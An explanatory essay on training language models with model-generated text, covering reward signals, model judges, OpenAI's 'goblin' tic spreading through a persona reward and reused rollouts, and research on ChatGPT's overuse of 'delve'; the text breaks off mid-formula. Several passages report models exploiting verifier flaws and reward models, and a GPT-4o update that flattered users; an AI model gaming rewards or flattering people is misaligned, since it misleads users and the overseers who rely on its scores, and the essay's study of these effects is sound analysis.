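# Training language models on generated text when nothing can check its quality

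## Why generated text cannot be checked for quality, and how it returns to training

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text, but models now generate part of it. OpenAI's public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data (material generated by models) alongside web pages, reference works and human writing. The training text totals more than ten trillion tokens.

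Developers can generate text cheaply, in whatever quantity their computers can produce. Much of it is poor, so it has to be filtered before the next model trains on it. A developer can test a computer program by running it, but a letter or an essay has to be judged by human raters, by models that predict what raters would prefer, or by models that give their own verdict. The next model learns from the text they select, including any habits that happen to come with it.

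### The stages of training

Most developers keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate model versions for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Together with two shorter stages that extend it, it took about 47 of the 56 days the team spent training the 32-billion-parameter model. The model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens and predicts each next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the true token slightly more probable. The team filters and weights the text beforehand, but during training the model learns to imitate all the text it is given, good or bad.

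The later stages, together called post-training, turn this imitator of documents into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts tokens, but now trains on prompts paired with example answers. Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 2.3 million of these examples. The next stage uses preference data, which consist of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. A developer can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores new answers, or can train the assistant on them directly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes.

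In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and learns from their scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the model write 16 answers to each question. Each answer *i* with score *r* then received an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

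Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The formula is the same wherever *r* came from, but the source of *r* is the main question in the rest of this subject.

### Two loops of generating and selecting

DeepSeek used a rule to compute *r* for mathematics problems. The model put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a suite of tests. These procedures are verifiers, and the known solution is ground truth, which does not depend on anyone's taste. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a whole argument, accepting a formal proof only if every step follows. The experimental model R1-Zero was trained without SFT, using only rewards from answer matching and code tests and an equally weighted reward for correct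 formatting. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote all the text it learned from, but the rewards added outside information because the solutions and tests did not depend on which answers the model was likely to produce.

Nathan Lambert notes in his post-training course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that models in large training runs exploit flaws in verifiers, such as graders and test harnesses, where they can. But a developer who finds such a flaw can show that the resulting answer is wrong and write a better test.

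If the prompt asks for an essay, the model writes sixteen, and each still needs a value of *r*. Olmo 3's training combined prompts like this with ones whose answers a program can check, all in a single run. Of roughly 105,000 prompts, about 83,000 concerned mathematics, code or precise instructions, and programs scored the answers. The other 21,000 or so were general chat. When a chat prompt had no reference answer, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3 32B, score the response between 0 and 1, and used that score as the reward.

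The two kinds of *r* behave differently when every answer is bad. If sixteen solutions to a problem are all wrong, they all score 0, so none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from them. But a judge with a sliding scale will rarely give sixteen dull essays exactly the same score. One scores slightly higher, and training pushes the model towards it, including towards whatever accident of wording raised its score.

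Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a model in training may find shortcuts to a high score when another model scores its output. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final round of reinforcement learning, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to such shortcuts.

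Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, suspects that the difference is visible in the products. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that developers are less likely to optimise style because it is much harder to measure. In *I wrote an AI textbook*, written after he finished a textbook with models' help, he asked why their writing had stagnated while their mathematics had advanced so far. This is one experienced user's impression, and it is hard to replace with a measurement because writing quality is hard to measure.

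### What a program can check in prose

A program can check a fair amount about generated text, including its word count, its spelling and whether it is in the right language. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the reasoning more readable. Olmo 3's prompts each had up to five constraints, with a function to test each one, and an answer was rewarded only if it satisfied all of them. Some facts can also be checked when a reference exists.

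Suppose the instruction is to describe a harbour in under 200 words, mention the ferry twice and use no semicolons. Software can check all of these requirements. A description can pass every available test and still be lifeless, because software cannot check whether the second mention of the ferry adds anything, whether the description has a voice, whether a third of the words could be cut, or whether "the harbour exhaled" means anything.

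The evidence suggests that quality in prose is more than opinion, because trained readers agree about it well above chance, though far from always. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed readers pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a chatbot, without saying which was which. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, kappa for writing quality was 0.41. It rose to 0.67 in a later round, where the machine excerpts came from models trained on the imitated author's complete works.

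Among 516 college-educated general readers it was 0.08. In the first round, the trained readers strongly favoured the human excerpts (an odds ratio of 0.13, where below 1 means a preference for human writing), while the general readers favoured the chatbots' excerpts (1.82).

Ratings of news summaries show a sharper split. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored. Any one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts also agreed with one another, with some help from a second round in which they could see one another's scores. Yet the two panels' average scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but showed no detectable dependence on which system had summarised it, so they may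 have been rating the story more than the summary. This is a single dataset, and Narayanan does not claim to know the cause.

So there is something to measure, at least among practised readers, but training requires too many measurements. R1-Zero's training used about five million answers (10,400 steps of 512 answers each). No panel of trained writers will read five million essays, and nobody has an inexpensive, independent test that reproduces the panel's judgments.

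### The substitutes

Developers therefore use stand-ins, and each one registers something a little to the side of quality.

| Substitute | What it registers |
|---|---|
| Paid raters | Which answer a hired person preferred, at working speed and under written instructions |
| User votes | What pleased someone at the moment of reading |
| Reward model | A prediction of the verdicts in its training pairs |
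| Model judge | Another model's verdict under a particular prompt |
| Rubric | How many listed criteria a judge finds satisfied |
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to a given model |
| Resemblance to admired texts | Closeness in wording or style to chosen human writing |

Paid raters come closest to a real check on quality, but any model trained on their choices inherits their limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality.

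User votes cost even less, but they can reward the wrong qualities. According to Lambert, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of its rewards, and that signal outweighed the others. The new version did well on benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, though expert testers said it "felt off". It flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Public leaderboards built on votes have a milder form of the same problem, since average users tend to prefer longer answers.

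A reward model is even less direct a measure of quality, because it only estimates preferences that were themselves an imperfect sign of quality. Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that isolates the effect. They treated one large reward model as the true measure of quality, trained smaller ones on its outputs, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones only. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, even after the score from the large model had peaked and begun to fall.

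In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how often scoring models agree with professional screenwriters about which of two story continuations is better. On 500 pairs, where guessing would match the screenwriters half the time, a conventional reward model agreed with them on 54%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 62%. A model that the researchers trained to reason about stories before choosing reached 68%. Newer judges may do better, but a signal that is right about two times in three is a much less reliable check than a compiler.

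Model judges also have biases, such as favouring length, and they score what the prompt asks them to score. For an earlier model, OLMo 2, the Allen Institute had GPT-4o score answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, according to *OLMo-Detect*. None of those measures how well the answer is written. DeepSeek instructed its judge to write its own answer first, compare the candidates with it, and then consider creativity "when needed".

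Rubrics break the question of whether a text is good into smaller questions, which makes a verdict easier to inspect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, says this makes quality tractable where no verifier exists. But a model still has to judge whether the text meets a criterion such as "the imagery is fresh".

Perplexity can catch gibberish but is otherwise a poor guide to quality. It measures how hard text is to predict, so a cliché lowers the score, while an exact, unexpected word raises it just as a blunder does. Older automatic metrics measure resemblance by counting the word sequences a text shares with a reference. Li and colleagues point out that this misses coherence and originality. Even text that closely resembles an author's work may not be as good. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models on individual authors' complete works,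 the trained readers picked the machine's excerpt about 74% of the time for fidelity to the author's style and 58% for quality.

### Four routes back into training

Generated text, once somebody has selected it or simply left it lying about, reaches later models by several paths.

Generated text can enter training data through web pages without the developer intending it. Guo and colleagues report that R1's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may have indirectly absorbed knowledge from those models.

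**Rollouts reused for SFT.** Near the end of R1's main round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled answers from the model, kept the acceptable ones and fine-tuned on them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the set at about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general queries. When a verifier accepts a solution, it also accepts the phrasing. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning, though no reward targeted it. Small sets of examples can also change a model's wording. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. R1 wrote "I" more often, after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on thousands of first-person examples that people and models had reworked from R1-Zero's output.

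**Preference pairs.** Models can write both answers in a pair, and a model can also pick the winner. DeepSeek made 66,000 pairs this way for its reward model, asking DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times with the order shuffled and keeping only pairs with clear differences. Ettinger and colleagues used no judge for Olmo 3's reasoning model. For 200,000 prompts, they treated an answer from Qwen3 32B as the better one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the worse, based on the models' general ability. Fine-tuning an early version of the Olmo model on the better answers alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those answers over the worse ones raised the score to 72.9. The gain therefore came from the contrast between the two models' answers, which includes every way the models differ.

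*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines an Olmo 3 recipe that combined 125,000 unjudged preference pairs with 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and a small set of longer conversations. Training on this mix more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on the unjudged pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the judged ones.

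**Another model's answers.** Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, is routine. Announcing the new models in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert wrote that the team had distilled its main recipes from a variety of leading models, open and closed. The reasoning model's SFT answers came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team had to delete examples that mentioned other developers and, for the larger model, examples in which the assistant claimed that another developer had made it. Turns of phrase are much harder to filter out than company names.

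*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as degradation that builds up over repeated generations of training on synthetic data, so a single round of distillation does not qualify. But the routes by which generated text returns to training do connect. OpenAI's models wrote answers that people put on web pages. DeepSeek's crawler collected some of those pages, and DeepSeek trained a model on them and developed R1 from it. R1 then wrote the answers to Olmo 3's chat prompts. An expression that OpenAI's models used often could have reached Olmo 3 this way without anyone at any of the three organisations deciding that it was good.

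## OpenAI's goblins: a rewarded word that spread through later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains why the company's models had begun putting goblins into their metaphors. It traces the word from a reward for style, through the rollouts that earned the reward, into the SFT data of a later model. The account is short and leaves out most of the raw counts behind its percentages, but it describes a widely used product and draws on training records that nobody outside the company can see.

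### A count that began with complaints

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it acknowledges that the rise may have started before GPT-5.1.

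No evaluation score had dropped, because most benchmarks check only whether an answer is right, and mentioning a goblin doesn't make a right answer wrong. The word was probably also rare, though OpenAI gives no base rate. If it appeared in 1 in 1,000 answers before the launch and 2.75 in 1,000 afterwards, someone who read 100 answers from the new model would have about a three-in-four chance of never seeing it, and a single "little goblin" would look like a harmless joke.

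A brief test can easily miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, ran four short prompts ten times each on five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers, both from the two oldest models. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. The post took the results as evidence against a cause in training from human feedback, and leaned towards a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and ten samples are very few for detecting a rare word.

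OpenAI could search for the word "goblin" once somebody had suggested it. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that most side effects of a reward will be harder to spot, because they will be changes in formatting or in how a model frames an ambiguous question. A word search would not find these changes. The essay adds that these side effects are probably much more common than the ones people notice, but that is a guess, because nobody has counted them.

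### What the Nerdy reward preferred

The word became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI looked at which conversations the word came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, called "Nerdy", was created with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). The prompt described a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

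A prompt like this invites whimsy, which explains part of the excess but not why the word became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the rollouts with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

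The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets. Some retellings say instead that the reward scored goblins 76.2% higher, which OpenAI never claimed. OpenAI does not give the size of the score difference or the number of datasets.

Even a small preference can matter, depending on how the training uses the scores. Under DeepSeek's advantage formula, if fifteen of sixteen answers tie and the other scores higher because it mentions a goblin, that answer's advantage is about 3.9 whether it leads by half a point or by a thousandth. In real training, other differences between answers would dilute the effect, and OpenAI does not describe its own formula. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how a judge's hidden preference reaches the model that trains on its scores, gives some experimental support for the general point. In two of its set-ups, replacing each group's eight scores with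 their ranks made no detectable difference to how much of the preference the model picked up.

The audit doesn't establish whether the reward responded to the word itself. Playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, and they may have scored well for being playful. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer noun in the same answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would have spread the word in either case, but the cause matters for the fix. If the reward favors playfulness in general, training could spread another word after "goblin" is removed.

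OpenAI had already seen a reward make a model overuse a theme. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a team that included Paul Christiano optimised a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, so the model learned to steer towards one whatever the prompt. That reward applied wherever the weddings appeared. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins appeared without that prompt.

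### From the Nerdy prompt to other prompts

To see whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. As an invented example, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it, tripling in both cases. This can happen because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

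OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. That caution is warranted, because two rates that rise together in one training run could have some other common cause, such as a second reward that favors whimsical language.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the idea in a controlled experiment, deliberately training two small open models to mention goblins. They sampled 10,000 user prompts, told Qwen3-4B to include a goblin in every answer, and kept the answers that did. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on these answers, changing only the system prompt between copies. Then they counted each copy's goblin mentions under system prompts it had not been trained with.

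The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread. Copies of Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 60% and 51%. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the behaviour spreads more widely when the training prompt leaves the model closer to its default persona.

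On its own, that result counts against OpenAI's explanation. A word learned under an eccentric prompt apparently need not leak at all. The researchers also found that earlier training changes the outcome, and this fits OpenAI's case much better:

| Goblin training | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|
| Under a distinctive prompt only | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a distinctive prompt | 68.0% |

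The rates in the first and last rows are averages over three such prompts. Training under a distinctive prompt barely changed the rate under other prompts in a model that didn't already use "goblin" regularly, but raised it by about 22 percentage points in a model that did. So the effect of a reward confined to one personality may spread further once the word is part of the model's ordinary vocabulary. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, since Zhao and colleagues used SFT for both stages, on much smaller models, and forced the word into every training answer.

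### The loop through reused rollouts

Reinforcement learning is only half of OpenAI's account. The other half concerns what happens to the rollouts afterwards. The full loop has five steps:

1. A reward favours playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn it contain a creature word.
3. Training makes answers like these more probable, so the word turns up in more rollouts.
4. The developer uses rollouts as examples for SFT.
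5. A model trained on those examples produces the word more readily.

In the fourth step, the word can spread without the reward. During reinforcement learning, a word becomes more common only while answers that contain it keep scoring well. SFT uses no score, so the model learns the word "goblin" along with everything else in the answer. If developers pair those answers with ordinary prompts, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the word will spread widely. OpenAI does not say which prompts it used, but it does say that reusing such answers as preference data can also spread a tic.

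OpenAI then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet in production it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers from the comparison.

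This is the best evidence for the loop, because the word kept appearing without the prompt that first produced it. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still part of that training. If it was, GPT-5.5 could have learned some of its use of "goblin" directly from the reward. OpenAI also does not say what share of the data the "many" examples made up, or how many of them were rollouts from rewarded runs.

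Four training runs from the same starting model could separate the effect of the Nerdy reward from the effect of reusing earlier rollouts in SFT. Two runs would include the reward and two would not. Within each pair, one run would reuse the rollouts unchanged, and the other would use the same rollouts with the creature words rewritten. Counting how often each resulting model mentions goblins in ordinary conversation would show how large each effect is and whether their combined effect is greater than their sum. This would be expensive with a frontier model, but smaller models could give a first answer. OpenAI has not reported any such comparison. Its audit established that the reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures and that such answers were in the next model's training data, but how much of the increase in goblin mentions came from the reused rollouts remains unknown.

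### The repairs and the later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the setting where the word was most common, but retiring a prompt does not change a model's weights, so the underlying tendency remained. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The instruction tells the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reports that the ban appears twice in about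 3,500 words of instructions. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban for users who want the goblins back.

An instruction in Codex does not affect ChatGPT. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), published six days after OpenAI's explanation, describes a long conversation with ChatGPT about a presentation. ChatGPT produced lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin," and the writer eventually added a ban on goblins to his own settings.

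The data filter may not catch everything either. It can delete answers that mention trolls, but it will miss other answers that the same reward favoured for the same whimsy. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which one model's positive sentiment towards some target passed to a second model trained on its answers, even though other models that knew the target had filtered those answers. Nobody has shown the same for goblins. Zhao and colleagues instead mixed in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt while they trained the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this largely confined the habit to the training prompt, cutting mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4% while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

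There seem to be no published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it is hard to say whether the new training data solved the problem. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt that lists stock words and phrases to avoid. The list includes "leverage", "foster" and "delve" but no creatures, which is indirect evidence that goblins are no longer a common complaint.

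## "Delve": an over-used word and the people who rated the answers

"Delve" became the best-known mark of ChatGPT's style in 2024. OpenAI could trace "goblin" through its own training records, but the researchers who have tried to explain "delve" work outside the company. They don't know what text ChatGPT trained on, who rated its answers or what instructions the raters had. They have had to rely on published text, Meta's open Llama models and raters they recruited themselves.

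### Finding the over-used words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024, some, such as "omicron", for obvious reasons. They worked down from the largest increases, setting aside every word that a scientific advance or world event could explain, until they had 50 unexplained words.

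They then checked which of the 50 words ChatGPT over-used. They took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, then write a new abstract from the summary. Of the words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. These include "intricate", "underscores", "realm" and four forms of "delve".

The form "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million. But the word stayed fairly rare in papers. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* counted 5,526 PubMed citations with "delve" in 2024 and 108,616 with "explore". Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out, so the model may have sped up an existing trend.

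The list also changes from model to model. When Juzek and Ward repeated the exercise with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 uses per million, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. The prompts differed slightly, though, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had intervened.

### Training data, architecture and a first test of raters

ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned its rate of "delves", 183 uses per million, from ordinary pretraining text. Juzek and Ward could not see its training data, so they counted the overused words in PubMed, preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a large collection of news text. "Delves" did not exceed 3.2 uses per million in any of them. The higher rate could still come from the SFT examples, which OpenAI has not released.

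To test architecture and tokenization (the way a model splits text into tokens), they compared two versions of Llama 2. Both have the same design and split text the same way, but only the Chat version went through fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Juzek and Ward measured how surprising each version found the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites:

| Average surprise per word | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
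|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model predicted the two kinds of text about equally well, while the Chat version predicted ChatGPT's clearly better. Since the two versions share an architecture and a tokenizer, post-training probably caused the difference. But the scores cover whole abstracts, so the difference could come from sentence structure or anything else typical of ChatGPT. The difference was also much smaller in Llama 3, where the chat model scored 1.174 on human text and 1.165 on ChatGPT's.

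Juzek and Ward then tested whether people had the preference. They showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had written for the same paper. One prompt had asked for some of the 21 words, and the other had banned them all. In 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.17).

The result depended on "delve". In half of the 30 pairs, one abstract used it in the first sentence, as in "This study delves into". For those pairs, participants chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time (p = 0.02). For the other pairs, they split almost evenly, and their slight preference for the listed words was well within chance.

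Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, the experiment came too late to show how people rated the word before it was notorious. They also note that the materials were flawed, because an abstract that reports no improvement on earlier work gets worse if it has to include "surpasses". They split the pairs only after noticing how often "delve" came up, so the difference needs a new test.

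### Llama before and after learning from feedback

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved both parts of the study. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2 Base and to its post-trained version, Instruct, and had each model continue them. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for Base, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The method picks up some noise, such as "radar", which was the subject of a few abstracts.

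Instruct had learned from preference pairs through DPO, but it had also gone through SFT. Juzek and Ward treat the preference stage as the most likely cause because they know of no evidence that SFT makes models over-use words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) now provides some. It asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base model of Olmo 3.1 never chose that word in 199 answers. It made up 14% of answers after SFT, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

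Evidence from stories fits a preference effect better. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four models contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" and the name "Elias". In Olmo 3's training data, stories with these words made up 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. But across all these stages, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained the words, too few for the models to have simply copied the pattern at its original rate. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage at which models lose the most variety differs between model families, so comparing Llama before and after all its post-training cannot show which stage made "nuanced" more common.

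The second experiment with raters bears on that question more directly. This time Juzek and Ward did not force any words into the text. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by how many words it contained that post-training had made more common, giving the most weight to the words with the largest increases. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract that were similar in length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score.

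The study recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. It excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the over-used words 52.4% of the time.

The effect is very small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published test suggests. The test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, but each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that accounts for this, but they report whether the figure differs significantly from 0%, when the question is whether it differs from 50%. Based on the regression's estimates, 52.4% is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

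Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have become wary of "nuanced" too, but Juzek and Ward say this needs more data.

The experiment also did not test "delve" directly. Because of the backlash against the word, the researchers excluded every version that contained any of the first study's 21 words. Neither study shows that raters prefer text because it contains "delve".

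### The Nigerian English explanation

The popular explanation started with an argument on social media, after the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email he had received was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Pulse Nigeria reported angry replies from Nigerians, many of whom consider the word ordinary in formal English. A Guardian column by Alex Hern, republished by AOL, then linked the word to the way OpenAI built ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises the theory that the model may have picked up its raters' formal vocabulary, because AI companies often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) gives another version, which attributes the word to Nigerian text on the web instead of raters.

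It is unclear whether Nigerians use "delve" more than other English speakers. Juzek and Ward checked regional English corpora and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of these corpora have only about a million words each, so a word that people use once or twice per million could easily be missing by chance. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian text as in American text. But the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs containing "delve" in a corpus of 400,000 words, and a single use can count twice, once with the word before it and once with the word after.

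There is also little public information about who rated ChatGPT's answers. The best-documented African work on ChatGPT was labelling text to train content filters, rather than choosing the better of two answers. Brookings' *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* describes Kenyan workers who labelled 150 to 250 passages of graphic text for this purpose in each nine-hour shift.

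Chooi's main contribution is a natural experiment. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria. If Meta used Scale's workers, which Chooi considers highly likely, Nigerians may have rated answers for Llama 2 but probably not for Llama 3.1. Chooi had base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same prompts, and measured how closely the frequencies of their word pairs matched those in Nigerian and American text. The base models were similar. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also preferred "it is" to "it's", which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach.

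This is the best evidence that raters' regional English can affect a model's style, though Meta may have changed much else between the two models, including the SFT data. The American and Nigerian texts also covered different kinds of writing. If anything, the result for "delve" itself goes against the theory, because Llama 3.1 used the word more often after post-training than Llama 2 did (12 word pairs versus 7, in similar amounts of text). Chooi considers these counts too small to support a conclusion either way.

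Nigerian English also probably doesn't explain the whole list. "Emphasize" is hardly a regional word, yet in the English sample in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), models used it 5,180 times, compared with 16 times for people.

Juzek and Ward suggest two other reasons raters might favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and may like words that were already becoming more common. Or they may be skimming unfamiliar text for little pay and treating certain words as a sign of quality. The 2025 experiment can't separate these explanations from the influence of regional English, because all its participants lived in the Global South. A reasonable start would be to show the same pairs to raters in Lagos and Leeds, with half of each group under time pressure.

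### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a bias that could affect raters anywhere. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour the more predictable of two answers even when the answers are equally good. The researchers call this typicality bias, and they write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

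$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the answer really is, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the model gave the answer before preference training. The number α sets how strongly raters favour predictable text, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Preference training usually rewards high-scoring answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

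$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

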